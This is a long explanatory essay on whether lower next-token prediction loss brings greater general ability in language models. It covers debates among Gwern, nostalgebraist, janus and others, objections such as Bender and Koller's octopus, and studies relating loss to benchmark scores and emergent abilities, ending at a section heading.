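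Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". He estimates human prediction loss at about 0.7 bits per character, and thinks the gap between humans and the best models of 2020 consisted largely of reasoning and common sense. For years he had found the thesis logically sound but unconvincing, because AIXI also works in theory but would need an impossible computer. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or a different kind of network. He changed his mind when OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could perform new tasks given a few examples in its input.

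### How far the loss can fall

Developers already had good evidence in 2021 that scaling up would lower the loss, since GPT-3 had continued the trend of much smaller models. They had less evidence about how far the trend would go. Gao points out that a straight extension of it eventually reaches a loss of zero, which is impossible because human text has some entropy. The curve therefore has to bend somewhere, and this could happen well above the irreducible loss if the remaining patterns are too hard for the network to learn.

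nostalgebraist mentions one way this could happen, which he takes from a 2020 paper by Sharma and Kaplan. The data might be shaped like a pancake, varying a lot in some directions and only slightly in others. A model would learn the broad directions first and then need vastly more capacity to make out the thin ones. nostalgebraist adds that the thin directions might contain many of the abilities people have in mind when they talk about general intelligence.

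### Why perfect prediction would be so demanding

Some text is very hard to predict without expertise. In nostalgebraist's examples, a model that couldn't write a textbook on étale cohomology, an advanced branch of mathematics, would have a higher loss than necessary on such textbooks. The same would be true for the transcript of a debate between leading economists if the model couldn't imitate the debate, including each economist's biases.

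Gao uses an idea he calls resolution to explain why a model might learn about the world behind the text as well as the words. Data have high resolution if few possible states of the world could have produced them. A written list of coin tosses has low resolution, and nothing can predict it better than a random number generator. A detailed video of the same tosses has much higher resolution, and the easiest way to predict it may be to simulate a spinning coin.

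Gao expects something similar with text. If a corpus contains only encyclopedia articles, learning which words go together might be the simplest way to predict it. Adding tweets, scientific data and other languages makes a model based only on word patterns much more complicated, because each new kind of text has its own patterns. A model of people and objects needs fewer additions, because the new text is still about the same people and objects. Gao presents this as an intuition with little experimental support. If it is right, the abilities needed to reach a low loss depend on how varied the corpus is.

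Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, goes further and argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled code. Computing the code is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible if the text is long and random enough. Suppose a web page lists a code followed by the password that produced it, a string of 20 random letters. The person who made the page only had to compute the code from the password, but a model predicting the page has to work out the password from the code. If it can't, its loss on the password is about 94 bits.

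Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model given only the methods section would have to work out what the experiment found. Reporters describe events that nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend days on a paragraph, but the model has to predict each word of it with a small, fixed amount of computation. Yudkowsky concludes that the task these models train on is harder than being a human.

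Critics accepted that performance on the task is not capped at human level, but disputed how much follows from that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compares the task to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program trained on the game will win just a third of the time, so the difficulty of perfect play is a poor guide to the ability of a player whose score is far from perfect.

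The password example also counts against the claim that loss can approach the irreducible loss. The code practically determines the password, so the password adds almost nothing to the entropy of the page. But any model people could actually build would still have a loss of about 94 bits on the password. So developers can't eliminate some of the reducible loss, however much they spend on training.

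### Form without meaning

The best-known objection to learning general ability from text is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intention from the expression. Because intentions concern things outside language, they argue, a system trained only on the form of language never observes what the forms refer to and so cannot learn their meaning.

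Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict how the second person will reply to the first. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Small talk goes well, because it only has to sound coherent. When the first person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks the first person, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar question.

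A model's failure to understand meaning raises its next-token loss only if it changes the text the model predicts. In the bear story, the octopus's reply differs from what the second person would have written, so the octopus would have a higher loss on the real reply, correctly reflecting the missing ability. But the octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and a corpus may contain nothing that tests this. A model could then reach the lowest possible loss without having that ability.

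The octopus has also read much less varied text than a language model has. It has seen one correspondence, while a web corpus includes survival guides and descriptions of how sticks break. GPT-2's answer is weak evidence about what a better predictor of such a corpus would write. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) observes that, on its own, the argument about form supports no predictions about tasks that take place entirely in language. It also doesn't justify strong predictions about models that train partly on images or labels.

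Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give part of the objection a mathematical form. They write M for what the speaker means, U for the utterance and C for the context, which speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after reading the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains even for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context would remove. In an example borrowed from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" to his coworkers. Suppose the word alone leaves four equally likely meanings, such as a request for a slab or a warning about one, but anyone on the site knows which he intends. Then H(M | U, C) is 0 bits and I(M; C | U) is 2 bits.

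From this they derive an upper limit on p, the probability of recovering the right meaning from the utterance:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

|M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. For the shout of "Slab!", the formula limits p to 1/4, the success rate of a random guess. No amount of training text can raise the limit, because it depends on the language and not on the learner. Cheng and Cotterell also derive a version for continuous meanings, such as colours, and report experiments that support the theory.

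The limit is less severe for a model given a long document. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model's input includes whatever part of that is written down, but not surroundings that nobody described. Where those surroundings affect what people write next, even an ideal text predictor has some uncertainty, which is part of the irreducible loss. Reaching that loss would therefore not give a model the abilities that depend on unwritten context.

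Philosophers disagree about whether the octopus grasps any meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning is only reference, the link between words and things, text alone may not supply it. But models can arguably represent what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, the way an expression presents its object. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model can in principle master language about as well as a person.

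Others reply that the structure of text matches the structure of the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses this idea as a possible answer to the octopus argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can map language models' internal representations of words onto those in vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. That result suggests text carries more information about appearances than the octopus argument implies. But the mapping connects one set of representations to another, and training on text alone does not automatically provide it.

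### Human mistakes and human limits

A good text predictor has to predict people's wrong answers as well as their right ones, like the blunders in the beginners' chess game. Suppose 70% of the people on a forum say that 17 × 24 is 408, which is correct, and the other 30% say 398. The best predictor gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for an average loss of about 0.88 bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the mistake 0.01 is more reliable at arithmetic, but its average loss on this forum is higher, at about 2 bits.

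Mistakes in human text don't necessarily make the better predictor less able. Yudkowsky distinguishes making an error from predicting one, which may require knowing both the right answer and the person who is about to get it wrong. A model could use a writer's earlier sums to judge whether they will write 408 or 398. nostalgebraist similarly describes much of language modelling as working out which abilities not to show. He therefore thinks the usual test, giving a model a prompt and reading the continuation, tends to underestimate what the model knows.

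This defence is limited because predicting a particular person's random slips would take a lot of capacity and save few bits. A model with limited capacity will usually spread its probability over the likely mistakes and use its capacity elsewhere. A perfect predictor could foresee every error, but real models need not be close to perfect.

A perfect predictor would have to surpass the people who wrote its training text, because the hash function and results section examples require it to do things those people could not. A model can also combine knowledge from many authors that no single author had. Models far from perfect may still be roughly limited to the abilities of the people who wrote their training text. Christiano asks whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. To forecast an election, for example,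 it could estimate the outcome directly or write out the steps a human analyst would take. If the second method works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

Text also omits much of human skill. People learn to ride bicycles and judge whether bread dough is ready largely without written instructions, and written descriptions may not capture these skills. So the claim that perfect prediction requires "a large fraction" of human abilities is plausible for work people do by reading and writing, but weaker for everything else.

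### Why rare inferences barely move the average

Even if perfect prediction requires general ability, a falling loss may reflect improvements in something else. Gao points out that training on log loss favours common surface patterns over rare inferences. A fluent paragraph full of false statements can have a much lower loss than a true paragraph with broken grammar, because grammar affects nearly every word and facts affect only a few. He imagines a model that memorises the name of every town on Earth and learns to make typos exactly as people do before it gets any better at logic.

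Suppose 5 tokens in every 1,000 depend on a hard inference, such as the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story. Model A learns to make these inferences, which raises the probability it gives to each of those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. Model B never does, but it gets slightly better at style and grammar, which raises the probability it gives to every correct token by a relative 2%, for example from 0.50 to 0.51.

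| Improvement | Saving on each affected token | Share of tokens affected | Average saving over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: hard inferences | log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.17 bits | 0.5% | 0.016 bits per token |
| Model B: style and grammar | log₂(1.02) ≈ 0.029 bits | 100% | 0.029 bits per token |

Model B ends up with the lower loss, although model A has gained an ability that model B lacks. Raising the probability of every token by only 1.1% would have matched model A's improvement. A drop of 0.016 bits in the average loss per token therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve mysteries or has become slightly better at placing commas. Model A's improvement is much easier to see on the tokens that depend on the inference, where its loss falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15.

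Rarer inferences can have too small an effect on the average loss to detect. If only one token in a million depends on some inference, learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.000003 bits per token. Two models' losses also differ on ordinary tokens. If those differences vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a bit, a test corpus needs about 100 billion tokens for that reduction to reach twice the sampling error. nostalgebraist raises the possibility that most of the abilities people care about lie in a part of the loss too small to measure.

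Gao's argument suggests that models don't always improve at inference and at surface patterns in the same proportion, which would make the average a less reliable guide. If models learn the common patterns first, a drop of 0.01 bits early in training mostly reflects better spelling and grammar, while the same drop much later could reflect a large gain in reasoning. Lower loss might still go with greater ability throughout training, but equal drops in loss would not mean equal gains in ability.

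nostalgebraist draws a somewhat different picture from the same loss function. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 saves a full bit, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 saves only 0.029 bits. Training therefore puts strong pressure on a model to fix whatever it is worst at, and he expects it to become passable at everything before it excels at anything. Which kind of improvement comes first depends on how common a pattern is as well as how badly the model predicts it. In the example above, the saving on each inference token was about 110 times as large as on an ordinary one, but those tokens were 200 times as rare.

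### Did a lower loss make GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2?

Enthusiasts in 2020 and 2021 relied mainly on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence that affordable drops in loss bring noticeable gains in ability. Gwern describes GPT-3's loss as about half of GPT-2's and asks what a further drop of 30% would bring. The halving seems to come from mixing units. His figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits, while his figure for GPT-3, 1.73, comes from a formula that OpenAI fitted in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats would be about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. If anything, this correction strengthens the enthusiasts' case, since a smaller drop would have produced the same gain.

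nostalgebraist questions the gain itself. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by giving it a prompt with, typically, 10 to 100 solved examples of a task and letting it complete another. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, an older Google model some 500 times smaller, which researchers had adjusted to each task with further training. He saw two explanations. Either GPT-3 had far more ability than the prompts brought out, or making the network 500 times larger had added very little.

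He prefers tests that give the system an incentive to use whatever ability it has, like a maze with food at the end. For a language model, this means training it further on the task or using it as part of an agent that earns rewards. A prompt tests both whether the model can do the task and whether it can infer which task the prompt's author has in mind. Larger models get better at both, so rising scores can overstate how much their underlying ability has grown.

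The pseudonymous researcher janus found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often didn't attempt a translation and instead produced a blank line or more French. The solved examples seemed to make the task clear to a model that was already a competent translator. janus also found that GPT-3 could sort a list of five integers 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain language, 50% of the time with ten examples, and 76% of the time when the prompt looked like code documentation and included no examples.

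In November 2021 nostalgebraist added a correction saying that P-tuning, a method that trains the prompt automatically, had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests. The smaller model's apparent advantage had therefore come partly from how researchers had tested the GPT models. He knew of no such results for GPT-3 itself, so it remained unclear how much its size had added.

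His other evidence came from reading samples. He thought larger models wrote sensibly for longer but then failed as badly as small ones. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies but is later alive in the hospital, and the text then turns into a cheerful film review. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes only a little less often. He expected future models to be very useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He thought they would more reliably produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it.

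### Small improvements over many steps

janus replied in a long comment that nostalgebraist had overlooked how small improvements add up over a long task. If a task takes 100 tokens and any bad token ruins it, the chance of success is the chance of getting one token right, multiplied by itself 100 times. The first two columns below give janus's example, and the third converts the chance for one token into bits:

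| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance that all 100 are | Equivalent loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.152 bits |
| 99% | 37% | 0.014 bits |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.001 bits |

Going from 99% to 99.9% saves about 0.013 bits per token, less than the hard inferences in the earlier example save, but it turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The third column equals the next-token loss only when exactly one token is acceptable at each point, as in copying out a sum. In most writing, several words would be acceptable, and part of the loss comes from uncertainty about which one the author chose.

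A model may also suddenly become useful once it is reliable enough. A larger system can work well if it is built around a component that rarely fails, with other parts to catch its mistakes, but the same system may be worthless if the component fails often. janus therefore expected jumps in what people could do with language models even if the accuracy of single predictions rose smoothly.

nostalgebraist had not considered this argument before and found it partly persuasive. He pointed out that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality had risen gradually. He suggested that most words in ordinary text are easy even for small models, and that a poor choice usually makes a passage odd without ruining it. The multiplication produces a jump only when accuracy on each step passes through a particular range, from about 90% to 99.9% for a task of 100 steps. He thought this might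 explain GPT-3's arithmetic, the one ability that he had seen appear abruptly.

nostalgebraist also responded to readers who asked whether a model must gain an ability at some definite point. He argued that, on a fine enough scale, a model improves gradually from chance, and the apparent switch depends on where the observer draws the line. His test on US presidents gave this some support. OpenAI had described small models as thinking that every president was George Washington, but when he gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of presidents to continue, the small ones often had the right name among their ten most likely answers.

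Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, were less favourable to him. He acknowledged in November 2021 that the organisers had shown two tasks on which performance rose smoothly with model size and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters. A later commenter on his post reported jumps on about a quarter of the tasks for PaLM, a Google model with over 500 billion parameters. Such jumps are what janus's multiplication predicts when the loss falls smoothly, so they don't refute the idea that the underlying probabilities rise gradually. But they show that a gradual rise can feel sudden to anyone using the model.

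### Two ways the curve could end

Gao (2021) described two futures for models trained on this loss. In the weak scenario, the loss drifts above the earlier trend and levels off too high, or it keeps approaching the irreducible loss so slowly that further progress isn't worth the cost. There are so many surface patterns to learn that no affordable model gets past them to the rare inferences. Models improve for a while, and then developers give up on scaling and try something else.

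In the strong scenario, the loss follows the trend down to the irreducible loss, or comes close to it, at a reasonable cost. For a long time, most of the improvement goes into names, facts and style, and reasoning improves only slowly. Then the model runs out of easy patterns, and further drops in loss have to come from the rare inferences. Reasoning could improve quickly from that point, although the loss curve would look much the same. Gao thought people would underestimate such a model until just before the change, because they would judge it by its reasoning so far.

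It would be hard to tell in advance which scenario was under way, because a loss curve that levels off might have reached the irreducible loss or stalled above it, and nobody knows exactly where the irreducible loss is. In the strong scenario, tests of reasoning would show the change but the loss would not, so someone who followed only the loss would miss the period that matters most for forecasting.

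Gao also considered avoiding both scenarios by training on a measure that gives more weight to logical coherence. He noted that people routinely improve a model's output by generating several samples and keeping the best. Choosing one sample out of n applies at most log₂(n) bits of selection, so choosing the best of 16 applies at most 4 bits to the whole passage. Memorising trivia could lower a model's loss by the same 4 bits without making its output more coherent. He thought that a training measure aimed directly at coherence could produce capable models much sooner, but that nobody had made one work well.

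### How the 2021 prediction has held up

The prediction that larger models would not be smart in new ways looks wrong about the systems developers went on to build. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-2 might occasionally write something that resembled a proof, but nobody found a way to make it do mathematics reliably. Solving mathematical problems reliably is an ability people can use, even if nostalgebraist might have called the difference merely one of reliability in 2021. He expected little to come of larger models' abstract reasoning.

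It is less clear how much of the improvement came from lower loss, because developers did not simply scale up GPT-3. Cheng and Cotterell note that post-training now routinely adds information that text alone lacks, above all through reinforcement learning on human judgements, and that the most capable models no longer train only on text. GPT-5 can also work through a problem at length before answering, which gives it a chance to correct its mistakes. janus had identified the lack of this chance as a serious weakness of GPT-3, which continued from its mistakes as if they were true.

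Some of nostalgebraist's other expectations fit this history better. In his exchange with janus, he described his own reasoning as a contest between a "babbler" that produces fluent arguments and a "critic" that rejects most of them. He took this as weak evidence that a language model would work best inside a larger procedure that could check its output. If he was right, the later gains came partly from what developers built around next-token prediction, so a finished assistant's scores don't measure how much ability a drop in loss adds. Scores from base models, which have had no post-training, are better evidence.

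## Do models with lower loss do better on tests of ability?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are too few models to show how closely ability follows loss, but several groups of researchers have since measured both on dozens of base models. Models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks. The relation is regular for scores averaged over many tests but often irregular for single tests, where scores can stay flat while loss falls considerably before they start to rise.

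### Thirty-one models on one line

Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models from nine developers, with between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters. They measured each model's bits per character on text dating from June to October 2023, which the developers were unlikely to have used for training. They then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Area | Text for measuring loss | Benchmarks |
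|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math |

The 1,900-token context limit applied to both the benchmarks and the text, and every question fit within it.

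Bits per character and average benchmark score had a correlation of −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean the models lay exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Squaring −0.93 gives 0.86, so differences in loss account for about 86% of the variation in average scores. The predictions of a straight line fitted to the data were typically off by 3.1 percentage points, measured as a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

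Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Most individual benchmarks also showed the pattern, although Huang and colleagues had expected them to be too noisy. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA (trivia questions), −0.89 for MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and −0.88 for HellaSwag, which asks what is most likely to happen next in a described situation. The models averaged above 80% accuracy on HellaSwag, which left little room to tell them apart.

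An error of 3.1 points is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but it matters when two models are close. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the error on the difference between two models is about 4.4 points. When the line predicts that one model leads by 10 points, that model is almost certain to be ahead. The chance falls to about 75% for a predicted lead of 3 points and 59% for a lead of 1 point.

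The overall correlation also rests on at most 19 general-purpose models out of the 31. The other 12 specialised in code or mathematics, and Huang and colleagues tested each only in its own field. Seven of the 19 were different sizes of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2.

Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they had probably trained on practice questions from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and perhaps on the test questions from MATH. To check for this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains some tokens to which a model gives low probabilities, so if even the lowest 20% have fairly high probabilities, the model probably trained on the text.

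The Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their loss predicted, so including them would have weakened the correlation. Leaving them out seems fair, because the evidence against them didn't depend on their distance from the line. But the check can't catch every case. The Deepseek-coder models also scored consistently above the line in coding. Huang and colleagues suspected that their developer had used private data resembling the tests, but had no reliable way to find out.

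The researchers acknowledge that they studied only base models and fairly short contexts, and that the result may not hold for models that haven't yet acquired the abilities being tested. They chose well-trained models because the scores of weak ones are mostly noise, so their straight line may begin above the point at which some abilities first appear. The correlation was also much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmarks, which the next section covers.

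Huang and colleagues nevertheless call the linear relation a "universal principle". That claim is too strong for a sample of models from one short period. The study dates from 2024, and newer models far outperform all the models in it.

### Reaching the same loss in different ways

If loss is a good guide to ability, models with the same loss should do about equally well on tests, however they reached that loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested copies saved throughout training on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text.

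Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, even when one was a small model late in its training and the other was a large model at an earlier stage. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with rank correlations between −0.95 and −0.996. The correlations are this high partly because most of the points are successive copies of the same three models, and nearly everything about a model improves as it trains, so the agreement between models of different sizes is more informative. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Llama 1, except early in the training of its largest version.

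A more recent study, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), examined what developers can do when they run short of new text. The researchers trained some models only on fresh text, some on the same text many times over, and some on a mixture of the original text and another model's paraphrases. They then measured each model's validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks. Models of every size and training method fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy. Among models with the same loss, accuracy barely depended on how they had been trained.

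All these models were small, with 14 to 600 million parameters. GPT-3 has almost 300 times as many as the largest of them. On harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, models of this size answer almost at random. Qin and colleagues therefore measured the models' loss on the correct answers instead, and again found a single curve. But that curve relates one kind of loss to another, so it is weaker evidence about ability than the curve for accuracy.

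Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested ways to lower the loss using only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing power. The loss fell when they used much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it less likely to memorise its training text. It also fell when they trained several models and averaged their predictions. On three benchmarks of basic science and physical common sense, their best group of models did 9% better on average than their best single model without the stronger penalty. A single small model trained partly on text generated by a group of models kept most of this gain.

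Kim and colleagues chose their methods by validation loss and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. Ability improved as the loss fell, so loss remained a good proxy in this case even when it was the target of optimisation. Adapted versions of their methods also worked for further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens and ordinary settings, the model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 31%. Eight copies trained on the same text with the new methods scored 41% when combined, slightly more than the 39% that ordinary training achieved with 73 billion tokens. These experiments used fairly small models and a few standard benchmarks, so loss might be a worse proxy at a larger scale or under stronger optimisation.

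### Why scores can jump while the loss falls smoothly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict such an ability. The jumps on BIG-Bench described earlier are examples. If the loss falls smoothly while a score jumps, either the scoring makes a gradual improvement look sudden or the ability appears only below a certain loss.

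janus's point about long tasks explains how scoring can produce a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with one acceptable token, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If mistakes on different steps are independent, a model with a loss of 1 bit per step completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows what happens as its loss falls by 0.2 bits at a time:

| Loss on each step | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
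|---|---|---|
| 1.0 bits | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 bits | 57% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 bits | 66% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 bits | 76% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 bits | 87% | 25% |
| 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

Each equal drop in loss multiplies the chance of success by four, but the first adds only 0.3 percentage points to the score, while the last adds 75. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with a loss of 1 bit per step would have a 91% chance of scoring zero and appearing to lack the ability entirely. If the test gave partial credit for each correct step, the score would rise steadily from 50% to 100% as the loss fell.

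*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the reported jumps in ability result from how the tests are scored. It reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice among several options is correct.

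They then looked at arithmetic, where the GPT-3 family had seemed to improve suddenly. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the strict rule but used many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule. Their explanation, like the table, assumes that mistakes are independent. They acknowledge that this isn't true, but the approximation still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

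Du and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese benchmarks, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Chance on MMLU is 25%, because each question has four options. The 28 smaller models were all still near chance on these benchmarks, so testing only those models would not have shown the loss at which scores start to rise.

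Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two measures that give partial credit: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Giving four options equal probability produces a Brier score of 0.75, and models with loss above the threshold did no better, so the threshold remained on both benchmarks. The researchers did not report the same check for GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps to solve, so strict scoring may still explain the jump there.

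The value of 2.2 also applies only to their corpus and tokens. Another developer's model could cross the same threshold at a different loss.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) suggests why partial credit may not remove a flat stretch. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 5%, with the other 80% spread over text that isn't an option. With more training, it learns what an answer looks like but not which one is right, and it gives each option 20%. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen by 2 bits, but the correct answer's share among the four options is still 25%.

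They measured this effect on 12 benchmarks with five families of models. For each question in ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, they calculated how closely the model's result followed the computing power used in training. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log probability of the correct answer, but only 40% did when it was the correct answer's share of the total probability of the options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and accuracy was even less predictable.

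The threshold on MMLU may therefore be the point at which models begin to distinguish right options from wrong ones. That would be a real change in ability, even if the loss on the correct answers had been falling smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump survives changes to the scoring rule, the prompt, and the mix of easy and hard questions, and if there is evidence of a new mechanism inside the model. The MMLU result holds up when the scoring rule changes, but Du and colleagues did not identify a new mechanism.

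### Single benchmarks and averages

Benchmark scores may follow loss predictably less often than these studies suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and others. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

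The 39% figure is the share of tasks on which a curve closely fits existing results. It doesn't measure how often forecasts from small models would be right about larger ones, and a close fit doesn't guarantee that they would be. Loss can still be useful on the other 61% of tasks. If scores stay flat and then rise sharply as loss falls, the model with the lower loss still does at least as well, so loss can rank models correctly even though equal drops in loss don't bring equal gains. Tasks on which scores fall, or rise and then fall, are a more serious problem because the model with the lower loss can do worse.

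Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern could change with details of the experiment. They compared two research groups' results on the same ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell irregularly while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other group's wider range. One would expect this if the relation is reliable across models with widely different losses but weak among similar models.

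Averaging removes some of these irregularities. Gadre and others, whose data Lourie and colleagues used, had found that single tasks were hard to predict but that averages over dozens of tasks followed much clearer trends. This helps explain the strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found for average scores. An average may be enough to track general progress, but it is less useful to someone worried about a particular ability, such as finding security flaws in software, because that ability may be one of the irregular ones.

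Some sceptics of scaling object more broadly that scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's size, training data and computing power to its loss, don't directly predict what the model can do. Users care about new abilities, and no known law determines which abilities will appear next or whether they will keep appearing. On this view, a forecaster who extends the loss curve and announces a date for human-level AI has mistaken a prediction about text for one about ability. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly noted in 2024 that loss is hard to translate into things that matter more to society, such as effects on jobs.

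The objection is right about what scaling laws contain, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that loss carries no information about ability. The studies above also found a relation between loss and average scores, so a forecaster could use a scaling law to predict a model's loss and then use that loss to predict its average score. The forecast would be only as reliable as the weaker step, which is the one from loss to ability. It would also miss any ability that first appears at a loss no existing model has reached. For example, the many loss measurements from the 28 small models in the experiment by Du and colleagues would not have revealed the threshold on MMLU.

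### Computing power and data as common causes

Computing power and training data could account for much of the correlation between loss and scores, as age does for shoe size and reading ability across a primary school. Partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related after removing the effect of a third. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power has a correlation of −0.9 with loss and 0.9 with scores. Given the overall correlation of −0.93 between loss and scores, their partial correlation is then about −0.63, which is still substantial. If the correlations with computing power are −0.95 and 0.95 instead, it weakens to about −0.28. The overall correlation could therefore mean that loss is quite informative about models of similar scale, or that it adds little to knowing how much computing power went into them.

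In experiments by Du and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, models with the same loss had similar scores even when they differed in size and in the amount of training data. If loss only indicated how much computing power a model had used, models that used more should have scored higher at the same loss. Loss therefore seems to capture most of what computing power contributes to these scores. But each group used one corpus and one basic network design, so their results don't rule out that models with the same loss would differ in ability if the corpus or design changed.

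The models that Huang and colleagues compared differed more in their corpora and designs. Mixtral and Jamba had quite different architectures from the rest but still fitted the line. However, the study didn't hold computing power constant, and the models' developers all trained on large amounts of web text, code and books at about the same time. None of the research described here combines the variety of that study with the controls of the smaller experiments on a large scale.

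A proxy can be useful without causing the thing it stands for, as long as the relation between them is stable. Sailors can use a barometer to predict storms because the relation between air pressure and weather stays the same from one voyage to the next. The relation between loss and benchmark scores has been stable for base models that developers trained in similar ways, so the next such model will probably have a higher average score if its loss is lower. This prediction is much less reliable for models built differently, including those with extensive training in reasoning after they have learned to predict text.

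## How much depends on which text the loss is measured on?

Huang and colleagues got their strong correlations by measuring each model's loss on text that resembled the benchmarks. Forecasters usually use the loss on a broad sample of text, such as a web crawl. A broad sample still contains much more of some kinds of writing than others, and the proportions affect which models have the lowest loss.

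### The mix can decide the winner

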